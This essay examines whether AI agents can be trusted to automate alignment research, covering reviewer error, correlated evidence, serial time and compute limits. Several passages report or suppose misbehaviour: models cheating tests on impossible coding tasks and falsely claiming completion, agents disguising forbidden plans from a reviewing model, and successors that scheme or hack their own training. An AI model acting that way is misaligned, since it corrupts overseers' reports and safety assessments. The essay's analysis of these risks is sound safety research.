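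Ngo's objection is much stronger for agent foundations. Researchers in that field could have agents compete to prove theorems from a fixed set of definitions, and they might get many theorems quickly. But the field's main uncertainty is which definitions to use, and ranking agents by the theorems they prove would favour definitions that make proofs easy. Agents can quickly test what follows from a proposed definition, but researchers would still have to choose the definitions themselves, which would take almost as much work as before.

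## Can anyone tell which of many lines of research has succeeded?

The case for exploring widely assumes that people will recognise a right answer when one of their projects produces it. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt this. In the paper that introduced hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, they argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is sabotaging the work.

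### How a safety assessment could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. Agents and people do the research, then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment could be a formal written case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

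The assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated. If developers rate a hundred systems 99% likely to be safe, about ninety-nine should be safe. A research programme can produce a reassuring number that isn't calibrated.

The paper is about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed. The developer then deploys a misaligned system, believing the research has succeeded. This is worse than finding no solution, because a developer who knows the research has failed can hold the system back.

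Such errors are likely because researchers can't safely test a dangerous system directly and have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests. Somebody must then judge how well each result applies to the real system and how much confidence the results together justify, given that many of them may rest on the same assumptions.

In other sciences, later experiments have corrected poor judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists accepted it for decades without good evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. That delay was not dangerous, but a wrong safety assessment might lead to a catastrophe before any experiment exposed the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note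 by a member of the institute's staff, suggests that this lack of safe feedback from real outcomes could make alignment research harder to automate than research on making AI more capable.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the empirical part of alignment research, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science. That optimism is more justified for a single experiment than for an overall assessment, since people can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of experiments even when each one is sound. But even routine experiments require judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. A reviewer who sees only the final score may not know that the agent made those choices.

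### Mistakes that reviewers tend to miss

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes, partly because developers train agents on human approval. This training improves the work when reviewers can recognise good work, but when their judgement is flawed, it teaches agents to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the filename reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might catch that, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from signs that are much harder for a reviewer to see.

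If agents produce ten times as many papers with the same error rate, reviewers face ten times as many errors and have less time for each paper. Some solutions may eventually depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow, so reviewers would be unable to find mistakes in them.

There is some evidence that agents produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Developers have since replaced both models. These figures count only the cases that people caught, so they don't measure how often bad work gets past a careful reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today. They worry about harder tasks, and about the stage at which agents start to invent the measures as well as improve the scores. A flaw in a measure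 would affect all the research that relied on it.

Steering the research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, is the most awkward of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks for a field that hopes to explore widely. Bowkis and colleagues mention it only in a footnote. In their sketch of a later stage of automation, agents propose new research paradigms while people act rather like a funding body, reading the results and deciding what to support next.

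No experiment measures whether a research portfolio is broad enough. Idea entropy can show that a portfolio is evenly spread, but only across categories someone has already defined. A reviewer can see that an important framing is missing only if they have already thought of it or some other clue reveals its absence. A funder could also pay for ten framings that differ mainly in vocabulary. Agents can make each line of research cheaper without making anyone better at judging whether the field is pursuing the right set of approaches.

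### When more answers reach the reviewers

Extending the earlier model slightly shows how imperfect reviewers affect a broad search. Suppose again that each framing has an independent 10% chance of producing a right answer. Also suppose that every framing that fails produces a wrong answer that looks like a solution, and that reviewers accept every right answer and one in ten wrong answers.

Each framing then has a 0.1 chance of producing a right answer that is accepted, and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance of producing a wrong answer that is accepted. About 53% of accepted answers are therefore right (0.1 ÷ 0.19), however many framings the field explores.

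| Outcome | 3 framings | 22 framings |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 27% | 90% |
| At least one wrong answer accepted | 25% | 87% |
| Only wrong answers accepted | 20% | 9% |
| No answer accepted | 53% | 1% |

With three framings, reviewers reject every answer about half the time, and the developer knows it has no solution. With twenty-two, reviewers almost never reject every answer. If the developer picks an accepted answer at random, its chance of adopting a right one rises from 25% to 52%, and a wrong one from 22% to 47%. The broader search therefore replaces most of the known failures with successes and unnoticed failures in nearly equal numbers.

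The broader search helps a developer a great deal if it would deploy even without an accepted answer, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. But if the developer would otherwise wait, the broader search more than doubles its risk of deploying a system based on a wrong answer.

The result also depends on how good the framings and reviewers are. When research takes fewer resources, long shots become worth trying, but if a framing has only a 5% chance of being right, only 34% of the answers accepted from such framings are right. If training for approval raises the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept from one in ten to three in ten, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 53% to 27% for the original framings. With three framings, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer is 25%. To keep it at 25% with twenty-two framings, reviewers could accept only about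 one in seventy wrong answers.

### Whether disagreement helps

A broad search is more likely than a narrow one to reveal reviewers' mistakes. With twenty-two framings, reviewers accept about four answers on average, and there is a 79% chance that these include both right and wrong ones, compared with 5% for three framings. If two accepted answers contradict each other, reviewers know that at least one is wrong and can look again before anyone deploys anything.

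A second review can take little work, because the second group of reviewers has to examine only the four or so accepted answers. If the second group is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that at least one wrong answer survives falls from 87% to 18%, and about 92% of the surviving answers are right. If the second group also accepts half of the wrong answers that the first group accepted, the chance falls only to 64%, and 69% of the surviving answers are right. The second group is therefore much more useful if it looks at the problem differently from the first.

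Rival schools find faults in each other's work that members of one school overlook, and a field with several active framings has more rivals to find them. This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, whose model has a single programme producing a single assessment. A reader of their summary on LessWrong asked whether the model could allow for many interacting parties, and why it drew on no theory of how science works.

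But rival answers may not visibly conflict. Suppose one project offers a training method that raises honesty scores, and another offers a theorem about when an agent keeps its goals. Reviewers could accept both, even if the training method fails on the systems the theorem describes. When the answers do conflict, the two research groups may disagree about what counts as evidence, so another experiment may not settle the matter. Reviewers then have to read several long arguments, each citing hundreds of agent-run experiments. With a deadline approaching, they may well choose the answer closest to what they already believed. Disagreement mostly helps reviewers who have time and some independent way to test the answers.

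### The backlog in other sciences

Other researchers already report that AI gives them ideas faster than they can test them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined usage data from Google's Gemini with a survey of scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

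Checking also takes up part of the time saved. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is less than two hours, so AI still saves many respondents more time than checking takes. Choosing what to test and then testing it is the bigger problem.

The survey may overrepresent heavy users of AI because, as Hall notes, the researchers recruited scientists through online panels. A longer backlog might also be harmless if the extra hypotheses aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, but suspected that many were worth considering. Nearly half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, although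 most reported broader research agendas.

Unlike biology experiments, most alignment experiments run on computers. Codreanu pointed out that computational fields can go from hypothesis to test without leaving the digital environment, which suggests a smaller backlog. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, more usefully distinguishes fields by how hard it is to check a candidate. In mathematics and program search, checking one takes almost no time or money, so researchers have made progress on decades-old problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

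Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark is like program search, because an agent can test another method in about half an hour. Predicting whether a future system will scheme is like biomedicine, where tests are slow and expensive, or harder, because there may be no test at all. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Alignment researchers will need ways to validate ideas for both kinds of problem.

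### Making research easier to check

Some remedies are already in use. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before training a model with it. The paper had to explain the motivation, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective and the data. The system then froze the text and published it with the result, so an agent couldn't change its rationale after seeing its score. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the work.

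These rules make it easier to find out what an agent did, but they don't stop every kind of cheating. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged, 26 involved rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which leaves the written description accurate. Eight were attempts to mislead the reviewing model by disguising a forbidden plan, and none of those reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people who read the papers catch more errors. Reading all 1,601 papers at ten minutes each would take one person almost seven working weeks.

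Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest condensing the research, which they call compactification. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. Developers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the original work's conclusions from them alone. People could then check a handful of studies closely instead of skimming thousands. The score gives some assurance that the short version is faithful, whereas if an agent just selected the most important papers, people would have to rely on its choice.

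The idea is untested. If the original research shares a mistaken assumption, a faithful condensation will repeat the mistaken conclusions and earn a high score for doing so. Condensation would help reviewers most with errors they would notice if they had enough time. If the research uses several framings, the condensed version would also have to preserve their disagreements, because reviewers could otherwise miss a sign that some of the research is wrong.

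Scalable oversight goes further and is meant to improve the judgement itself. A debate or similar procedure could split a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer more reliably. But some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. For example, experts might have to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming, and they could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Existing procedures also lack a good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities with correlated uncertainties. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting questions is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment.

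They also propose an experiment that could replace the invented error rate in the model above with a measured one. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. Repeating this with different review methods would show which errors reviewers miss and how often. Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but even a rough rate would help a developer decide how many framings its reviewers can handle.

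The remedy with the most direct experimental support helps agents decide which experiments to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that agents can propose far more experiments than they can run. The paper's agent improves a machine-learning program by repeatedly modifying it. At each step, it generates fifteen possible modifications, and a preference model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Only the winner gets a full run. One version of the preference model reads the plans, the code and earlier results. The other also runs pilot experiments for up to five minutes.

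Foster and colleagues tested both versions of the preference model on 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each attempt. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 without a preference model to 0.711 with the reading version and 0.729 with the pilot version. An ideal selector that could try every candidate without using up any of the 24 hours scored 0.748, so the pilot version achieved about 70% of the possible gain. Agents using either version matched the ordinary agent's final score after about 15 hours. But each version beat the ordinary agent in only about 59% of comparisons between randomly chosen runs, and the lower end of the margin of error was barely above 50%.

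Pilot experiments made the choices much more accurate. In separate tests on pairs of candidates, three commercial models picked the better one 65–67% of the time by reading alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 79%, and four hours to 84%. Short trials can evidently be a good guide to a long run when both are scored on the same measure.

Chen and colleagues want similar forecasters for alignment failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. That seems a sensible use, but Foster and colleagues used only one benchmark and one agent system in their tests, and none of the work was alignment research. They also point out that their models can't reduce the resources needed for any individual check.

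Choosing the candidate that will probably score best could be the wrong policy for comparing framings. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice of what to run next should also reflect how much a result would reduce uncertainty. An experiment that might refute a popular framing could be very valuable even if it improved no score. A preference model would need a common measure of value to rank that experiment against a promising training method, and the framings differ on what that measure should be.

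## Is there enough time and computing power to explore broadly?

An agent can test a new training method in about half an hour. Other alignment research is a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so a field can run out of time for it while still having plenty of researchers and money. Exploring many approaches at once also takes computing power, which AI companies want for building more capable models.

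### Work that extra researchers can't shorten

Nate Soares of MIRI set out the problem in 2022 with a toy model. In it, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, and the steps within a chunk have to follow one another. Four researchers could take one chunk each, but no number of researchers could finish in less than 25 years.

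Soares was arguing with people who defended their work on more capable AI by saying it helped alignment even more. In the model, if powerful AI is 26 years away, the field finishes with a year to spare. If someone's project completes all 900 years of divisible work but brings powerful AI forward by two years, the field finishes a year too late.

Soares classed theory as serial work, especially the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds. One of his examples of serial work is general relativity, which required Einstein to rethink basic ideas for years. Observing how present models behave is much easier to divide among many people working at once. Soares placed much of current alignment work somewhere in between.

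A thousand copies of an AI that thinks at human speed would still need 25 years for each chunk, but a faster AI might need less time. It would have to work 12.5 times as fast as a person to do 25 years of work in two years, and 2.5 times as fast to finish the five-year pieces in that time.

These figures assume that the whole chunk is thinking. If 5% of it is experiments that can't run any faster, those take 15 months. That leaves nine months for the other 23.75 years of work, so the AI has to think almost 32 times as fast. If experiments make up 8%, they take the full two years. Faster thinking would have helped the *Athanor* agents little, since they mostly waited for jobs to finish. It could help far more with a theory of agency, which needs few experiments, but AI has shown the least ability to do that kind of work.

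Critics of the toy model pointed out that its examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers have made very fast progress in wartime by dividing up the work. Its defenders answered that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has worked out how to approach it, and that nobody had yet done this for alignment. Disagreements about how much of alignment is serial are therefore often about how to approach the problem. Someone who thinks iterative alignment is roughly the right approach has no reason to expect a 25-year chunk of serial work.

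### When nobody knows which path is short

Soares later argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people won't finish in a quarter of the time. Newcomers with the talent to lead research usually pursue their own directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known researchers, had programmes with so little in common that neither sped up the other. Soares guessed that good assistants and support might double a leading researcher's pace. If every direction would take 30 years to succeed, adding more directions doesn't produce a solution sooner.

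Several readers replied that the directions probably differ in length. If some are short and nobody knows which, separate searches are a sensible way to find a short one. Soares had conceded that extra people would help at least a little for this reason. One reader who defended separate searches added that such searches still can't help if every direction needs some minimum time.

The two positions fit into one model. Suppose every framing would eventually succeed, after at least five years of work plus a further period that averages 25 years and varies widely (an exponential distribution). The field has two years. If AI makes the work k times as fast, two years hold 2k years' worth of it, and the chance that at least one of n framings succeeds is

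1 − exp(−n(2k − 5)/25), provided that 2k is greater than 5

| Speed of research | 1 framing | 3 framings | 10 framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 times as fast | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 5 times as fast | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| 12.5 times as fast | 55% | 91% | over 99% |

At human speed, ten framings are no better than one, because none can finish in under five years. At five times human speed, going from one framing to ten raises the chance of success from 18% to 86%. Cheap labour alone would leave research at human speed, so the case for exploring widely under a short deadline depends on AI making each line of research faster as well as cheaper. These percentages are far too high, because in the model every framing eventually succeeds.

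Young fields may also be slow for a social reason. Soares thought that technical fields often begin with subtly bad concepts, which a later generation learns well enough to replace. A reader estimated that a demanding new field needs 30 to 40 years to mature and knew of no case in which anyone had shortened that time. Developers can train a new AI model in months, so generations of AI researchers could pass much more quickly. But each model learns from the same literature, and the agents in the August experiment mostly followed the dominant papers instead of replacing their ideas.

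### Limits on using many agents at once

Even when research can be divided, adding researchers can speed it up only so much. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many robots, but two research teams may have the same idea. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, includes this limit in a model of technological growth. In standard models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine the work.

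Trammell gives two reasons why even AI research can't make use of unlimited agents. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them, whereas faster chips would. Agents also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. This is easier for them than for people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects a large but limited one-off gain from this.

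The same uniformity is a handicap when the work needs different ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but for now the copies share their biases.

If only a limited number of agents can usefully work on one approach, a company with more agents than that has a reason to pursue several. Suppose each approach can use 100 agents before any more would start repeating the others' work, and the company has 1,000. It could then pursue ten approaches at once without slowing any of them. As far as agents are concerned, a short deadline would be no reason to pursue fewer, though people would still have to direct and judge the work on ten approaches instead of one.

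Nobody knows how many agents can work on an alignment problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this limit in any field and proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The ten alignment failures from August would suit such a test, and the limit might differ between failures.

### The window for using AI on safety

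How much serial time the field has depends on when AI becomes useful as well as when it becomes dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and now at METR, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the plan of using AI to make later AI safe needs a period in which AI greatly improves safety research but isn't yet too powerful to control. This period must be foreseeable and last at least six months or a year without an extraordinary slowdown. The plan would fail, she said, if AI passed some threshold of generality and became superintelligent within weeks.

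The plan could also fail if AI acquires its abilities in an unlucky order. Cotra's main worry of this kind is AI that is brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety research. It might only be able to make its successors learn from less data. People could then see superintelligence coming for six months or a year but have no AI able to help them prepare. A narrow system like this might also find a design that becomes generally capable very quickly.

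Dangerous skills might also arrive before protective ones. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, gave the example of a specialised model that could design new viruses before any model understands medicine and society well enough to plan a defence. Cotra answered that people should specialise now in whatever AI will be slowest to take over, such as stockpiling protective equipment. The same advice applies to alignment. If AI will be late to learn how to develop theories of agency, and such theories need the most serial time, people have more reason to work on them before the window opens.

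Cotra expects AI to help with a large part of safety research, because much of it resembles ordinary machine-learning research. At the time of the interview, Cotra's friends in safety research were already getting big speed-ups from AI. Cotra expects less help with work further from machine learning and software, and is doubtful about moral philosophy and policy design. The period when AI can help with the research and is still safe enough to use may therefore differ for each framing. For iterative alignment, that period has arguably begun, but for agent foundations it might begin only weeks before AI becomes too dangerous to use. Developers could use part of the period to train AI to be better at such work, but that would leave less time for the research itself.

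### How fast AI is speeding up research

In November 2026, two reports showed how far companies had automated research on AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The evidence they could publish centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4.

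Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's judgement that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but this may not settle Tadepalli's doubt, which was about the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

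Researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.
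3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary gain is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up as much. At that pace, one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take two and a half years. Automation would then come close to the 12.5-fold target.

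Cotra derived the tenfold figure from assumptions, however, and calls it very uncertain. It also describes labour on work that agents do well. By Cotra's formula, ten times the labour with no extra computing power makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, so a 25-year chunk that relied on experiments to that extent would take nearly eight years. OpenAI's survey implied a gain of about 1.3 times from the newest models, which would cut the 25 years to 19.

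OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in, and high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code (the software that runs finished models). People at OpenAI still choose which ideas to pursue, so they would still choose the framings.

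In October, by contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if AI's help has mostly made up for ideas becoming harder to find. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it rests on an internal index that had risen steadily.

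For alignment, a research speed-up matters only relative to the speed-up of AI development. Suppose dangerous AI was four years away, but development now runs twice as fast, leaving two years. A line of alignment research that agents also make twice as fast still gets four years' worth of work done. One that they make three times as fast gets six years' worth, and one that they can't help gets two, half of what it would have had at the old pace of AI development.

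### Who can pay for it

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. By the November report, the figure was $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. Chen and colleagues reported that running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour. At that rate, $2,400 a day would pay for about 25 agents working around the clock.

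Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year for one researcher, twice what the same researcher would earn at $150 an hour. A group that wanted five such researchers on each of ten framings would need $30 million a year for AI use, on top of salaries and GPU rental for experiments. That is a small sum for a leading AI company but a large one for a small nonprofit. Companies also pay only the cost of running their own models, while outsiders pay the listed price. An outside group needn't use as much AI as OpenAI does, though, especially if its research is mostly conceptual.

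Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a much faster drop than average. At the average rate, work that costs $2,400 today would cost about $185 in a year.

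OpenAI's researchers have spent more even as prices fell, because they run more agents and move to stronger models. A group that is content with last year's abilities will save a lot. Those abilities may well be enough for outcome-graded alignment tasks, since Claude Opus 4.8 already beat the human ideas in August. But a cheap older model is a poor substitute in conceptual work, where even the newest models are unproven. Falling prices will therefore help most with research that is already cheap.

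Computing power is also a limit. OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and alignment research has to compete for it with capabilities research. Cotra thinks the companies' plans are most likely to fail because they never move much of their AI labour to safety. The companies haven't said in their published plans what share they would move, and they will be under great pressure from competitors at the time. Cotra suggests that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might put 100 of them on safety. That could still be more labour than its human safety team supplied, but it would be a thousandth of the total while everything else was speeding up. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fixed share of its computing power, but the team lasted less than a year.

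Restricting dangerous models doesn't automatically free up computing power for alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The share of GPUs that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving capacity to other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what happens to computing power when new controls prevent its original use. A company could reserve that computing power for neglected alignment framings, but it would have to decide to do so beforehand.

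### Access to the newest models

Outsiders would have to explore the framings that AI companies don't favour, and they may not be able to use the best AI at any price. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company with a long lead might keep its strongest models to itself, or charge as much as it could have gained by using the same chips for its own research. Cotra expected the first stage of automated AI research to be fairly open, because the leading companies would be close together and investors would want sales. The gaps between companies could widen later, because a small head start becomes a bigger lead when growth keeps accelerating. A funder could protect itself against rising prices by buying chips or shares in chip makers, but chips are less useful without permission to run the latest models on them.

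Outside researchers already lack access to some of the most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see in its public models and becomes clear only when the unreleased ones are included. Kirgis and colleagues could not include Claude Fable 5 in their study because Anthropic limits its use for AI research. These limits may be wise, since an outsider who can automate alignment research can probably automate capabilities research too. But they leave the most capable automated researchers with the few organisations whose framings already dominate the field.

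In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause widens the gap between the models Anthropic's researchers can use and those available to everyone else.

### What a delay buys

Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which gives its alignment researchers a two-week head start if they can use the model during that time.

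Six weeks is long enough to run 21 of the August experiment's 48-hour searches one after another. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the postponement in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. On that estimate, the field as a whole gains time for one more search. Anthropic may still gain more from the six weeks if it spends them on safeguards it would otherwise have skipped.

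Neither figure matters for a line of research that needs years. Cotra would prefer society to spread the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI over 10 or 20 years instead of one. One of Soares's 25-year chunks would fit into 10 years if AI made the work 2.5 times as fast, or into 20 years if AI made it 1.25 times as fast.

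## Is relying on automated alignment research itself a single bet?

Suppose an AI company assigns twenty-two framings of alignment to agents that are all copies of one model. The company can use their results only if the model does honest, competent work, the reviewers can tell good research from bad, and the developers are right about how far to trust the model. If any of these conditions isn't met, the work on all twenty-two framings may fail together.

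This problem would remain even if no two agents had the same idea. Some shared risk is normal in any field, but automation amounts to a single bet if the shared risk is large and people are doing little other work that would still be useful if the plan failed.

### How far the companies share the plan

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give AI a growing part in making later AI safe. The plans differ in how explicit they are about an expected "crunch time", a period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research.

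OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve every other alignment problem. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), lists three priorities in *An Alien Mind*. The first, which he calls by far the most urgent, is to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but puts this work first.

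OpenAI also admits that the plan may not work. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but concedes that nobody has proved this. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI that fully drives its own improvement.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for automating alignment research in August, saying that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In the October version of its safety roadmap, the company called it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In the same update, Anthropic retired the roadmap's alignment goal, which concerned Claude's constitution, while it reconsiders which goals would be most effective. For now, its only commitment in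 the alignment part of the roadmap is to keep the public constitution up to date.

Three companies have different models and build trust in them in different ways. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning, while Anthropic's assessments combine automated audits with evidence from inside the model. One company's approach could therefore fail while another's worked, so the companies might seem to be making three separate bets.

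But a success at one company does not make the others' systems safe. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 80% chance of keeping its own AI safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, but the chance that all three do is 51%. If a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, having three companies follow similar plans adds to the danger unless they quickly adopt whatever works.

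### Why separate studies can fail together

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Copies of a model share weights, architecture and training data. Agents trained against the same reward model, which scores their answers, also inherit its biases. Reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake, and many studies use the same methods and concepts.

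Human researchers share reviewers, methods and concepts too, so their work is far from independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research is likely to be more correlated because the agents also share a common origin, in addition to these links. A safety assessment may also draw on a much larger body of AI research, which makes the links harder to spot.

In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each offering evidence that its successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But they might all assume the persona selection model, a theory that a language model learns many characters from its training text and that later training selects one of them. If the papers share a doubtful assumption like this, the risk is much higher than it looks.

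Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developers start with a 20% chance that the successor is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming. Ten independent papers would cut the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers would look just as reassuring for a scheming successor. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

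More papers of the same kind barely help, because the chance can't fall below 2.4% however many the agent writes. Adding one paper that does not rely on the assumption would halve the chance to about 1.2%. Developers who want more certainty should look for evidence with a different basis, even if it costs far more than another paper from the same agents.

Pachocki gives a reason to doubt methods that rely on a well-behaved persona. If developers take a model whose thoughts seem aligned and train it hard to achieve very difficult goals, it may learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goals. Even if ten studies done before such training were all sound, their conclusions could be wrong about the model after training.

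Correlations between papers can also appear suddenly. If the successor learns gradient hacking, meaning that it manipulates its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. Other correlations can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these facts determine the third. Research papers can depend on one another in similar ways.

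Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as Bayesian belief networks, which show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This would help with dependencies that someone has thought of, but the network would probably leave out an assumption that everyone takes for granted.

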